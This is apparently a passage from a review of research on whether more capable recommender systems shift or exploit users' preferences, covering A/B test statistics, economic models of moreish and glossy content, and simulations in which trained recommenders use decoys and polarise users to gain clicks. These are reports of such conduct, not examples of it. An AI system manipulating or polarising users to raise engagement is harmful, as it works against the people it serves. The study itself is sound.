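Shifting a user's tastes can increase a recommender's total reward even if it raises her click rate only slightly, provided the shift lasts. Suppose a system passes over fifty posts that each have a 12% chance of a click and shows fifty with a 10% chance instead, because these will shift the user's tastes and raise her later click rate by 0.05 percentage points. The system loses one expected click and needs 2,000 further recommendations to recover it. At the pace of Narayanan's TikTok example, half a million videos in four years, that takes about six days.

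Freitas-Groff's point about noise is therefore the better objection: the reward may be worth having, but the system has to discover that it exists. The same difficulty faces a company that compares two versions of a recommender in an A/B test, and there it is easy to quantify. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, give a standard rule for the number of users needed in each group:

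n ≈ 16σ²/δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference the company wants to detect, and σ is the standard deviation of the measure across users. The rule allows a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists and gives an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting a true difference of size δ.

The 16 comes from those two percentages. The difference between two group averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). A difference counts as significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, and the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors larger than that for 80% of tests to reach significance. Setting δ equal to the total of 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives 15.7σ²/δ², which rounds to 16σ²/δ².

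Suppose 10% of users click. For a yes-or-no outcome, σ² is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. If better matching raises the click rate by one percentage point, the company can detect the increase with 14,400 users per group. Detecting a 0.05-point increase caused by a change in users' tastes would take about 5.8 million per group, because an effect one-twentieth the size requires 400 times as many users.

Effects this small are normal in the industry. A rise from 10% to 10.05% is a relative change of 0.5%, and Kohavi and colleagues write that changes typically move a measure by less than 1% of its starting value, and rarely by more than 0.3% at Microsoft's search engine Bing. They also describe a sixteen-week test at Obs, a Norwegian hypermarket chain, which compared square and rounded buttons in its web shop with about 977,000 users per group. In one group 10.07% of users put something in their basket,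 compared with 10.14% in the other, a difference that could easily have been chance. By the rule, Obs would have needed about three million users per group to detect a difference of that size reliably.

A learning algorithm has an even harder task, because it must work out which recommendations caused the change. If a hundred posts contributed equally to the rise of 0.05 points, each added 0.0005 points, and isolating the effect of one post would take about 58 billion users per group. Real models need far fewer because they pool evidence from similar posts and users. But whether a user clicks on a post is clear within seconds, so a system that learns from both clicks and such changes will first learn to match posts to existing tastes.

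The 5.8 million figure overstates the difficulty in one respect, because it assumes a single yes-or-no outcome per user, while a feed records hundreds. Suppose users' personal click rates vary around 10% with a standard deviation of five points. If each user sees 100 posts, the requirement falls to about 216,000 users per group. Showing them more posts then helps very little, and even an unlimited number would leave the requirement at 160,000, because the users would still differ from one another. *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments* (2024) includes this limit in a formula where part of the variance remains as long as the same users stay in the test, so a company can't fully make up for a shortage of users by running the test longer.

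### Selection through A/B tests

Two groups of 5.8 million users make up little more than 1% of a service with a billion users, so Facebook or YouTube may be able to detect effects that a Norwegian shop's data would be too noisy to show.

A company can benefit from a difference without being sure it exists. Suppose it always keeps whichever version scored higher, and one version is really better by 0.05 points. Counting one outcome per user, it will keep the better version about 65% of the time with 100,000 users per group, and 88% of the time with a million. Under a stricter rule it would change versions less often, but the changes would still favour the better one. Over many tests, these small gains add up. Microsoft runs 100,000 A/B tests a year, according to Kohavi and colleagues. At Airbnb, 250 experiments on search results over eighteen months raised bookings per visitor by 6% in total,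 although the average successful one added only 0.3%.

Krueger and colleagues' game suggested that this kind of selection can favour influence even if no model plans it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues write that choosing which recommender to deploy means implicitly choosing which internal states to induce in users.

But influence can help a version win a test only if it affects the results before the test ends. Suppose version B starts with a click rate 0.05 percentage points below version A's because it shows people things they don't yet like. Their tastes then shift, and B gains 0.01 points on A every week. B matches A in the sixth week and leads from the seventh, but its average since the start of the test stays below A's until the eleventh.

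| Length of test | B's average lead over A, in percentage points | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | −0.045 | Drops B |
| 6 weeks | −0.025 | Drops B |
| 11 weeks | 0 | Has no reason to prefer either |
| 16 weeks | +0.025 | Keeps B, if it can detect the lead |

Detecting the lead at sixteen weeks would take about 23 million users per group by the simple rule, four times as many as before. A company could look only at the final weeks, when B's lead is larger, but to do so it would have to expect a slow effect.

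Defenders of this reply would need evidence that platforms run tests for months, or use measures that detect slow changes in users early, to show that selection favours such changes. A company that stops its tests after two weeks will mostly select for better matching to users' existing tastes, along with any influence that works within days.

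## The case that the harm lies in what is being optimised

On a third view, cases like the autoplay queue are the main problem. A system can harm people without changing their preferences, by serving impulses that they would not endorse on reflection. Whether a more capable system helps or harms depends on its objective. A stronger recommender that maximises watch time will find more episodes that the viewer can't stop watching, but the same technology could find him a good place to stop if the objective rewarded that.

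*Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) gives a philosophical version of this view, using Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires, which are desires for things, and second-order desires, which are desires about what to want. A smoker who is trying to quit wants a cigarette and wishes he didn't. Brown argues that recommenders frustrate second-order desires because clicks and watch time don't reveal them. If someone scrolls past one video and stays on the next for twelve seconds, she may enjoy such videos and want more. It may have caught her eye even though she thinks such videos are a waste of time. She may have watched it because she hated it, or not watched it at all because her husband had started talking to her. The record is the same in each case, so predicting those twelve seconds more accurately doesn't reveal which explanation is right.

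### Two selves sharing one feed

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) turns this idea into a mathematical model. It starts with a party guest who has eaten nearly all the potato chips in front of her. A host who concludes that she loves chips and refills the bowl may be making things worse, though refilling a salad bowl would probably be fine. Like the host, the platform in the model wants its users to be happy, but it can observe only how long they stay, so any harm comes from misreading their behaviour.

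A user goes through a feed one item at a time, and two selves share control of when to stop. The impulsive self reacts first. If an item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the reflective self decides. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app in the first place, knowing roughly how a visit tends to go. Kleinberg and colleagues measure the user's welfare by the reflective self's gains and losses alone. Four quantities determine what happens:

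- p, the "moreishness" of the content, is the probability that the impulsive self carries the user on to another item.
- q, its span, is the probability after each item that the reflective self still wants more.
- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- W is the value of what the user would otherwise do in the time one item takes.

A session has two phases. In the first, the reflective self is still getting something out of the feed. It loses interest after each item with probability 1 − q, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of v − W. In the second, the reflective self has had enough, but the user can't leave until the impulsive self lets go. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W. Adding the two phases gives:

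expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

More moreish content therefore makes sessions longer and lowers their value. If the net value would be negative, the user stays away altogether.

Suppose W is 1, v is 2, q is 0.8 and p is 0.2. The user wants five items, gains 1 from each, and overstays by a quarter of an item. The company tries two new recommenders. One finds items that are harder to stop watching, which raises p to 0.8. The other finds items that hold the user's considered interest for longer, which raises q to about 0.886.

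| Feed | Items per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.25 | 4.75 |
| More moreish (p = 0.8) | 9 | 1 |
| Longer span (q ≈ 0.886) | 9 | 8.5 |

Both new feeds lengthen sessions by 71%, so a company that judges its A/B tests by session length would rate them equally good. But the moreish feed cuts the user's net value by almost four fifths, while the other nearly doubles it. The moreish feed does this without changing her preferences, since v and q are the same as before.

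A stronger optimiser of session length would raise p further. At p = 5/6 the average session reaches ten items and its net value falls to zero. Just beyond that point the user quits, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey", so the company sees usage climb steadily and then drop to zero. A weaker optimiser that reached only p = 0.5 would have left the user with a net value of 4.

Greater capability isn't always harmful, even with this objective, because gripping items are often more valuable too. Suppose v equals 2 + p, so that value and moreishness rise together. As p increases from zero, sessions keep getting longer, but the user's net value rises from 5 to a peak of about 6.5 at p = 0.55, then falls to zero at about p = 0.90. Improving the recommender therefore helps the user until p reaches about 0.55 and harms her after that.

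Engagement can be a poor guide to value even when nobody acts on impulse. Someone who wants to fix a tap may have to watch a long series of videos when one short video would have been enough. With p at zero, a feed with v = 2 and q = 0.8 gives five items and a net value of 5, while one with v = 1.3 and q = 0.9 gives ten items and a net value of 3. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content and the best content for the user strictly differ, the most engaging content either is more moreish or has a longer span and a lower value. They also prove that engagement is a good guide if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. If p never exceeds 0.05 and every option's average value is within 0.05 of 2, a user whose ideal session lasts five items loses at most about 0.6 when the platform maximises engagement rather than value to the user.

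The model leaves out habit and assumes that users correctly anticipate the average value of a visit. A user who underestimates how long she will stay could keep returning to a feed that makes her worse off.

Users can try to correct a feed, as many of the listeners who rated songs to train an algorithm evidently did, but their impulses make this difficult. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) describes someone who opens a music service at work to hear calm music, while the service benefits from whatever keeps autoplay running longest. If catchy songs keep it running for ten tracks and calm ones for five, the service will keep choosing catchy songs unless she refuses them more than half the time.

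Offering more choice may not solve the problem either. If each suggested video has a 20% chance of appealing to the impulsive self, a screen of five has a 67% chance of containing at least one that does. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) makes the related point that even when a platform wants to recommend enriching content, one very tempting item can stop users from choosing the others, however good those are.

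### When better data helps and when it hurts

The platform in the two-selves model misreads its users, whereas the one in *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2024) understands them rather well and maximises profit. It offers them one product at a time. Each product is either good (value 1) or bad (value 0), and users learn which by trying it. Bad products eventually produce bad news, but some are "glossy": attractive features hide their faults for a while. The paper gives the example of mobile games such as *Candy Crush*, which draw players in with polished graphics and early success. Gloss wears off at a rate ρ, so it lasts 1/ρ on average.

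The platform charges a price equal to the user's current confidence that the product is good. (On a free service, the revenue would come from advertisers.) Before AI arrives, neither the platform nor the user knows which products are glossy. Afterwards, the platform can tell from the behaviour of similar users, but users don't realise this.

Suppose that, of 100 products, 50 are good, 25 are bad and glossy, and 25 are bad without gloss. A user who keeps using a product and gets no bad news can gradually rule out that it is bad without gloss. If gloss rarely fades, her confidence that the product is good rises from 50% towards 50/75, or 67%, and the price rises with it. If the product is glossy, she ends up paying 0.67 for something worth nothing. The platform could have used its data to protect her, because a product without gloss has a 67% chance of being good and a glossy one has no chance.

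Whether the platform uses the data to protect her depends on how long gloss lasts. The platform has a reason to steer her away from a glossy product, because it is certain to disappoint her eventually. But no bad news can arrive while the gloss lasts, whereas a product without gloss has a one-in-three chance of being bad and driving her away early. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if gloss fades fast enough, the platform steers users away from glossy products, and better data benefits both sides. If it fades slowly enough, the platform steers users towards them, and better data harms users while still raising profits. The theorems cover only these two extremes. In between, the outcome depends partly on how quickly bad news arrives and how much the platform discounts future revenue.

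The planning horizon matters here too, but a longer one can help users as well as hurt them. The platform's earnings from a product depend on the user's current confidence in it, not on whether it is glossy. A myopic platform would therefore have no use for the new data. Only a platform that looks ahead has a reason to exploit gloss or to steer users away from it.

A wider range of products can increase the harm to users. If each product has a one-in-four chance of being glossy, a platform with three products has a 58% chance of having at least one glossy product to offer, and a platform with ten has a 94% chance. Acemoglu and colleagues show that adding another product lowers users' expected welfare when gloss lasts, users can't easily tell products apart in advance, and there are already enough products. Under those conditions, better data and a larger catalogue, which both make a recommender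 more capable, do more harm together.

The harmful result depends on users not knowing what the platform knows. If they knew, they could treat any unexpected offer as a sign of manipulation, and the platform could no longer profit from its data. Most people now know that their feeds are personalised, but that doesn't mean they know which recommendations to distrust. Acemoglu and colleagues leave open whether manipulation would persist once users got used to the new conditions.

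### Optimising an incomplete objective

Both models are examples of how a system that optimises only part of what people care about may sacrifice the rest. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about when this happens and illustrates it with a content recommender. The recommender's designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing, and total utility is the sum of the four. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the sum of the squares of the four amounts cannot exceed 100. The designer finds diversity and wellbeing hard to measure, so the system's objective includes only revenue and engagement quality.

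Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 1 each, and diversity and wellbeing at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources to the first two, the total rises to 20, when all four stand at 5. But the system is scored only on revenue and engagement quality, so it keeps shifting resources until those two reach about 7.1 each and the others fall to zero. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start, even though the system's score rose at every step.

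The theorem says that this kind of optimisation eventually pushes utility below any level one cares to name, whichever qualities the objective includes, provided that it leaves at least one out. It needs several assumptions:

- The qualities compete for a limited resource, so more of one eventually means less of another.
- Pushing far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns can ensure this.
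- At least one omitted quality can fall very low.
- The system pursues a fixed objective all the way to its maximum.

Attention is limited, and diminishing returns are plausible for a feed. The other two assumptions fit less well. Users can close the app, which limits their losses, at least if they notice them. No real recommender reaches the maximum of its objective, and companies revise their objectives, as X did when it cut the weight on replies. The theorem is better evidence of the direction strong optimisation pushes in than of how far any existing feed has gone.

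Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to avoid this result. The system could hold the omitted qualities constant, which is hard if nobody has listed them. Or people could keep updating the objective to include whatever matters most at the time. Updating guarantees improvement if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. A company that makes its recommender stronger may therefore need to revise the objective more often.

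The objective also affects what creators produce. In the model in *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024), ranking by engagement encourages creators to put effort into tricks that game the metric. If all users are alike and would get some value from even the most basic content, engagement ranking leaves them worse off than random recommendations would. With two types of user, it can leave them better or worse off.

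Changing the weights in a ranking algorithm can cause harm even if the algorithm becomes no more capable. In *Ranking for Engagement*, Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2025) model a platform that ranks news by clicks, likes and shares. People with extreme views are more likely to like and share, so giving those reactions more weight raises engagement but also increases misinformation and polarisation. Facebook gave such reactions more weight in 2018. Using surveys from Italy and the United States, Germano and colleagues found that people who got political information online then became more extreme relative to those who didn't. The two groups may have been diverging for other reasons, but the result fits the model.

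### Whether people know what they value

To claim that a feed has made its users worse off, researchers need a measure of welfare other than engagement, and they usually ask people what they value. But people may misreport this. They may say they want documentaries because it sounds better than wanting gossip, or call their habits an addiction because newspapers do. Nature Asia (2025) summarises research by Anderson and Wood in which Instagram users overestimated how addicted they were, and media coverage describing use as addiction may have contributed.

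One can also doubt that the reflective self's preferences should take priority. Someone who plans a month of documentaries and then watches comedies may have been wrong about what she would enjoy. Kleinberg and colleagues assume the reflective self's point of view and don't argue against this possibility.

Defenders of the third view can reply that some of the evidence comes from what people do. Brown cites an experiment in which most participants set binding limits on their own screen time without being paid to. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that if many users leave as soon as the app prompts them to take a break, the impulsive self was probably keeping them there. They also suggest that when sessions get longer while fewer people open the app, the content has probably become more moreish.

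Comparing two feeds also helps, because exaggeration that is equally common among both groups of users cancels out. But it may not be equally common, since a feed of celebrity gossip could make people feel guiltier per minute than a feed of science videos. Misreporting makes it harder to tell how much harm a feed does, but it doesn't make engagement a better measure of welfare.

### Whether competition would punish regretted feeds

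If users regret the time they spend on a platform, a rival could win them over by offering a better one. The two-selves model supports this to some extent. Suppose a new competitor raises the value of the user's alternatives, W, from 1 to 1.2. She would still use the original feed, whose net value falls from 4.75 to 3.7, but she would leave if the company had made its content more moreish, because the net value of that feed falls from 1 to −0.8.

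Ichihashi and Kim (2022), in *Addictive Platforms*, show why competition may not be enough to prevent addictive design. In their model, a more addictive platform is less worth joining, but once people have joined, each further minute on it is more tempting. Consumers anticipate this when deciding which platforms to join. Competition discourages addictive features by giving consumers alternatives, but it also gives each platform a reason to use those features to take consumers' time from its rivals.

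Whether competition helps a consumer depends on how scarce her attention is. If she has little to spare, a monopolist already gets all of it and gains nothing from making its service addictive. Two platforms would compete for the same minutes, which gives each a reason to make its service more addictive. If she has plenty, a monopolist makes its service more addictive until she is barely willing to join, and a rival limits how far it can go. With the formulas from Ichihashi and Kim's illustration, a consumer with 0.6 units of attention gets a benefit of 0.15 from a monopolist and 0.11 from two competing platforms. With 1.5 units, she gets no benefit from the monopolist and about 0.02 from the competitors.

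This reply depends on people using several platforms at once. If consumers could join only one, competition would drive addictiveness to zero. In practice, many people divide their time between several apps, so the case of scarce attention seems realistic. Ichihashi and Kim also find that platforms that earn money only from a fixed price, not from attention, choose zero addictiveness. This supports the third view's emphasis on the objective, although consumers are not always better off paying.

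Competition between platforms may also affect advertising. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) finds that Instagram might respond by showing fewer ads if a competitor switched to extremely addictive content. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (2026) examines users who can choose among items from several platforms, each of which reports strategically on its own items. Wider choice benefits users, but distorted reports can cancel some or all of the gain.

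### Where the three views disagree

Russell expects users' tastes to shift when a company makes its recommender more capable, while sceptics expect the service to match existing tastes better. On the third view, tastes may stay the same, but users are not necessarily better off. People also already have the urge to watch one more video, and a system can get better at matching it. This could be manipulation on Sunstein's account even if no preference shifts.

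The views also lead to different remedies. Farquhar and colleagues' method removes a system's incentive to change users' preferences, but it would do little about the moreish feed, which relies on preferences users already have. Making the system myopic would do little either, since it could still choose each item to keep the user watching. On the third view, the company has to change what it rewards the system for. But a better objective doesn't remove Russell's worry. A system rewarded for users' considered approval could get more of it by serving them well or by changing what they approve of.

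## Simulated users: whether stronger algorithms shift preferences more

A simulated user is a program that receives a list of items and returns clicks. Researchers can test a weak recommender on it, undo the effects, and then test a strong one on the same user. They can't do this with a real person, and the comparison can help them choose between the three views. Because researchers can reset simulated users and read their preferences directly, most studies that vary the algorithm itself have used them. The drawback is that someone must first specify how the user reacts to recommendations, or train a model to imitate the reactions in a platform's logs.

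### Scoring preferences before the feed

*Understanding or Manipulation* (Zhu, Qin and colleagues, 2022) provides the most direct comparison. It examines whether newer ranking models get more clicks because they predict users' preferences better or because they exploit weaknesses in how people choose.

The researchers first show each simulated user every available item on its own and record the probability of a click. Because the user sees no other items and has no history with the recommender, they treat these probabilities as the user's initial preferences. The items with the highest probabilities are the user's favourites. They then train a recommender and let it choose lists of items for the same users.

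Two measures describe each list. The click rate is the average probability of a click across the items shown, and the favoured share is the proportion of expected clicks that go to favourites. If three items have click probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4, and only the second is a favourite, the click rate is 0.6 and the favoured share is 0.9/1.8, or 0.5. The Manipulation Score combines the two measures:

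score = exp( max[0, (F₀ − F)/(F₀ + F)] + max[0, (C − C₀)/(C₀ + C)] )

F and C are the list's favoured share and click rate. F₀ and C₀ are the same quantities for an unbiased ranking, which orders items by initial preference. A list scores 1 if its favoured share is at least as high as the unbiased ranking's and its click rate is no higher. The highest possible score is e², about 7.4.

### A decoy on the list

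A decoy is an option that few people want but makes a similar, slightly better option look attractive. Zhu and colleagues consider a traveller choosing between means of transport, each with a travel time and a price. Three of these can be labelled a train, a bus and a worse bus.

| Option | Time | Price | Chance of a click when shown alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 0.1 | 0.8 | 52% |
| Bus | 0.8 | 0.2 | 50% |
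| Worse bus (the decoy) | 1.0 | 0.4 | 40% |

When an option appears alone, the traveller judges it by the sum of time and price, so the train is the favourite. When several options appear together, the traveller tries to avoid regret, which is the total amount by which the other options beat a given option on time or price. With only the train and the bus on the list, the train has a regret of 0.6 because it costs that much more, and the bus has a regret of 0.7 because it is that much slower, so the traveller favours the train. Adding the decoy, a worse bus, raises the train's regret to 1.0 because the train also costs 0.4 more than the decoy. The original bus beats the decoy on both time and price, so its regret stays at 0.7 and it becomes the more likely choice.

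The order of the list matters too, because the traveller always looks at the first option but looks at the second 80% of the time and the third 60%. According to the first version of *Understanding or Manipulation*, a list with the train on top has a click rate of 0.2559 and a favoured share of 0.4992. Putting the two buses on top raises the click rate to 0.2642 and cuts the favoured share to 0.2415. With the first list as the baseline, the second has a Manipulation Score of about 1.44.

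The score can make an inaccurate recommender look manipulative, as the same example shows. Suppose a middling option (time 0.45, price 0.5) replaces the decoy. Moving the train from top to bottom then leaves the click rate at 0.2663, so the platform gains nothing, and cuts the favoured share from 0.4508 to 0.2140. Yet the score is about 1.43, almost the same as with the decoy, because the first term of the formula rises whenever favourites end up low on the list. The score also ignores how much the user loses. Here the favoured share falls by more than half, although the traveller liked the bus almost as much as the train.

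### Three ranking models compared

For a more realistic test, Zhu and colleagues used a model trained to imitate clicks in a large set of web search logs. Three of them had earlier helped develop the model. The test used 35,000 search queries with ten candidate results each. In each trial, they drew five of the ten results at random and had a recommender rank them.

The experiment compared three recommenders. DeepFM scores each item independently, as X's ranker does. LambdaFM uses the same network but learns which item in a pair should come first. SetRank takes the whole list as input, so it can learn how one item affects clicks on another. Half of the training data came from unbiased rankings and half from a "greedy oracle", which tries every order of the five items and picks the one with the most expected clicks under the user model. In the table, accuracy is the probability that a recommender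 scores a clicked item above an unclicked one.

| Recommender | Accuracy | Click rate | Favoured share | Manipulation Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased ranking | – | 0.1961 | 0.8383 | 1 |
| DeepFM | 0.6602 | 0.2010 | 0.7467 | 1.1217 |
| LambdaFM | 0.6669 | 0.2012 | 0.7188 | 1.1537 |
| SetRank | 0.7054 | 0.2031 | 0.7293 | 1.1382 |
| Greedy oracle | – | 0.2323 | 0.5500 | 1.3838 |

The two extremes show that a system could, in principle, get many more clicks from these simulated users by working against their initial preferences. Per thousand items shown, the greedy oracle gets about 36 more clicks than the unbiased ranking but about 37 fewer on favourites.

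The three trained models provide much less evidence about the effect of strength. SetRank is clearly the best predictor, but LambdaFM has the highest Manipulation Score. Zhu and colleagues describe SetRank's click rate as much higher than DeepFM's, although it is only 1% higher in relative terms. All three models capture less than a fifth of the extra clicks available to the greedy oracle. The results table has no margins of error, so small differences between the models may be due to chance.

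The training data had a larger effect. As the proportion of greedy data grew, all three models got more clicks and sent a smaller share of them to favourites. Zhu and colleagues found the same in the transport example. DeepFM changed gradually as they added data from decoy lists, while SetRank changed abruptly once the proportion was somewhere between 40% and 80%. They also report that SetRank sent the largest share of clicks to favourites of the three models when its training data contained almost no greedy lists. This last result needs some caution because the paper is inconsistent about which end of its scale stands for greedy data. But it makes sense that a model better at learning patterns would be better at either recommending people's favourites or exploiting their weaknesses, depending on its training data.

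When all the data came from the greedy oracle, SetRank put the user's favourite at an average position of 2.999 in the list of five and the least favourite at 2.996. The average position is 3, so on this measure SetRank no longer favoured what users initially wanted. DeepFM still put the favourite higher, at 2.56, compared with 3.47 for the least favourite. Companies train recommenders on data that earlier recommenders collected. If the earlier ones exploited users, a stronger successor might do so more thoroughly, even if nobody changed the objective.

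Zhu and colleagues conclude that "real users can also be heavily manipulated", which is a stronger conclusion than an experiment with a click model can support. In this model, showing an item alone is the same as putting it at the top of the list. Search engines rarely put poor results there, so the logs contain little evidence of how people would react to them. The greedy oracle also searches 120 orders for the one with the most predicted clicks, which tends to select orders whose clicks the model overestimates.

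This experiment doesn't measure preference shift either. The user sees a single list, and an item scored on its own afterwards would get the same score as before. The decoy changes only the user's choice, as when a shopper picks a different wine because of what is next to it on the shelf. Exploiting a decoy could well be manipulation on Sunstein's account, even without a shift in preferences.

### Preferences over several rounds

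Two further experiments by Zhu and colleagues do measure shifts in preference. After several rounds of recommendations, they again show the user each item alone and compare the new list of favourites with the old one. The measured shift runs from 0, when the two lists are identical, to 1, when they share no items. This procedure is close to offering a person a neutral menu before and after the recommendations.

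In the first experiment, a user chooses among 100 items on ten topics for up to 20 rounds. The user has limited time, and better items use up less of it, so a recommender can get more clicks by moving the user towards topics with better items. One recommender does not use the user's clicks during the session, while a second does. The second got 2.7% more clicks, but the favoured share fell from 0.53 to 0.32 and the preference shift nearly doubled, from 0.0074 to 0.0140. A planner that looked ahead to all the remaining rounds caused a shift of 0.0203, compared with 0.0024 for recommendations based on initial preferences alone.

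The planner's click rate was lower than that of the unbiased recommendations in each of the first nine rounds and higher from the tenth round on. A company that stopped its A/B test after nine rounds would therefore have dropped the planner, as the company dropped version B in the earlier example of a slow effect on tastes.

The planner moves users towards better items, which many of them might welcome. Zhu and colleagues still call this manipulation because they use the term for any change in preference during use that brings the platform more revenue. The jazz playlist would count if the listener stayed subscribed. They leave intent out of the definition because it is hard to establish and makes no difference to the consequences for users. But the definition also leaves out whether those consequences are good or bad, so their results are better read as evidence about influence than about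 manipulation.

The second experiment isolates one component of capability, access to the user's latest clicks. The simulated user is a model trained on logs from popular NetEase games. Zhu and colleagues built two versions of each of three recommenders, one that receives the latest clicks and one that doesn't. The training data came from a reinforcement-learning system that maximised clicks.

| Recommender | Click rate, without → with latest clicks | Favoured share | Preference shift |
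|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.464 → 0.486 | 0.697 → 0.637 | 0.7575 → 0.7655 |
| DIN | 0.453 → 0.481 | 0.692 → 0.674 | 0.7566 → 0.7640 |
| BERT4Rec | 0.457 → 0.495 | 0.695 → 0.611 | 0.7558 → 0.7687 |

With more context, in this case users' latest clicks, all three recommenders got between 5% and 8% more clicks, a smaller share of the clicks went to favourites, and preferences shifted further. This is probably the best simulated evidence that a stronger recommender influences users more, because the two versions of each recommender differ in only one respect. But the additional shift is small. A ranker that used only initial preferences still produced a shift of 0.6495, even though practically every click went to a favourite, so about 85% of the shift under the trained recommenders would have happened anyway. When most of the training data came from this unbiased ranker, the versions without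 the latest clicks caused the larger shift.

The user model may also make stable tastes look like new ones. It predicts a player's next click from earlier clicks. In the logs, people who have clicked on one kind of item probably click on it again, often because they liked it all along. When a simulated user clicks on something unfamiliar, the model raises its estimate for similar items, and Zhu and colleagues record a shift in preference, though a real player might only have revealed an existing taste. Horta Ribeiro faced the same ambiguity with people who commented on milder YouTube channels before commenting on extreme ones.

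### Safe shifts

The penalty that Carroll, Dragan and colleagues proposed depends on predicting how a recommender would change its users' preferences, but a company's logs contain only the lists users were shown and what they chose. Their model therefore estimates a user's current preferences from past lists and choices, then uses an assumed rule linking preferences to choices to predict what the user will pick from the next list. Training adjusts the estimates until the predicted picks match the real ones. To test a new recommender, the model generates a pick from the recommender's first list, adds it to the user's history, and repeats this for as many lists as needed.

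The researchers used two simple versions of "safe" shifts. In one, users keep their initial preferences. In the other, preferences develop as they would under random recommendations, which the researchers call natural preference shifts. They scored the items users picked by three sets of preferences: users' actual preferences at the time, their initial ones, and those they would have had under random recommendations. The policy's score is the sum of these three scores.

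The experiment used simulated users whose tastes correspond to directions on a circle, like points on a compass. A myopic policy maximised immediate engagement, and a reinforcement-learning policy maximised engagement over the whole interaction. A third policy also used reinforcement learning, but its reward included the two safe-shift measures.

| Policy | Value by current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Total |
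|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Penalised reinforcement learning | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The reinforcement-learning policy's total score was 35% worse than the myopic policy's, which was 40% worse than the penalised policy's. The totals include engagement, so these percentages don't measure how far preferences moved. On engagement alone, the reinforcement-learning policy did best, beating the myopic policy by 31%. But it had driven nearly all users to one region of the circle, and the items they picked were worth nothing on average by their initial standards. The myopic policy moved users the same way, but not as far.

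This supports the claim that a longer planning horizon can increase influence. But Carroll, Dragan and colleagues say they chose the set-up so that a reinforcement-learning system would act on its incentive to change preferences. They made users' choices less random in two regions of the circle, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving users there. The experiment therefore assumes Russell's idea that some people are more predictable than others. The penalised policy's high score is also unsurprising, because it was trained to maximise that score. The researchers say it gave up a little engagement, but by their figures it got 30% less than the unpenalised policy, which a company would be unlikely to consider a small loss.

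The choice of safe shifts also affects the ranking of policies. The two unpenalised policies pushed simulated users towards one region, while users given random recommendations drifted towards the opposite one. That helps explain why the reinforcement-learning policy did even worse when judged by natural preferences than by initial ones. If users had drifted the other way under random recommendations, the same policy would have looked safer.

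The prediction method worked reasonably well. When the researchers trained policies on the learned model of users rather than on the simulated users themselves, the model correctly predicted that the penalised policy would score higher. But it predicted a total of 7.17 for the unpenalised policy, when the true figure was 3.36. A company relying on such a model would have chosen the penalised policy, but would have greatly underestimated the damage from the unpenalised one.

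### Simulations that assume polarisation

Kasirzadeh and Evans studied a recommender that offers 30 political posts, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. They assumed that seeing a post from the other side makes a partisan user more likely to click on posts from their own side, based on research in which exposure to opposing views made people more partisan. They trained a reinforcement-learning algorithm that is guaranteed to find the best policy eventually.

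With left-wing users, the algorithm spent roughly the first quarter of the session inferring their politics, then showed them mostly right-wing posts in the second quarter and mostly left-wing ones in the second half. With right-wing users it did the reverse. It also used this three-stage strategy on partisan users who had not been part of its training. One simulated user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on a right-wing one. Showing this user seven right-wing posts instead of left-wing ones loses about two clicks. If those posts raise the user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts to 75%, the maximum the researchers allowed, then the next fifteen left-wing posts bring about five extra clicks. Centrists could not be polarised in this simulation, and the algorithm showed them what they liked.

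A much cruder policy earned about as many clicks. It recommended posts at random for the first ten turns and then stuck with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that the algorithm kept learning to polarise users when a safer policy would have done nearly as well. The result also suggests a platform would have gained little from the more sophisticated algorithm. The crude policy also polarised users, though by accident, because its random phase included some posts from the other side.

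*Hidden Incentives*, by Krueger and colleagues, also includes a simulated news site. Each time the recommender puts an article at the top, the user becomes more interested in its topic. Users also become more likely to return if they like the top article and less likely if they don't. The researchers trained simple recommenders either in the ordinary way or with population-based training, the selection method used in the game described earlier. Over 20 trials, the added selection made recommenders more accurate sooner and made users' interests change faster and further. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user was left.

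Selection produced larger shifts than ordinary training did at the same accuracy when recommenders were more than 60% accurate, but smaller shifts when they were weaker. So influence may not rise steadily with capability, and an experiment that compared two weak recommenders could miss an effect that appears only in strong ones. Krueger and colleagues also tried moving each recommender to a different simulated audience at every step, so that it would not benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the game but not on the news site.

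Krueger and colleagues stress that their simulation produces shifts by construction, and that the experiment tests only whether selection makes them larger. A related result supports the sceptics' point that learning to change people is harder than learning to match their tastes. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, a 2022 simulation study, gave a recommender an explicit reward for moving simulated users' beliefs. The recommender pushed them towards both extremes, but it needed a million simulated sessions of training, more than a version without that reward.

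### When a weak algorithm is enough

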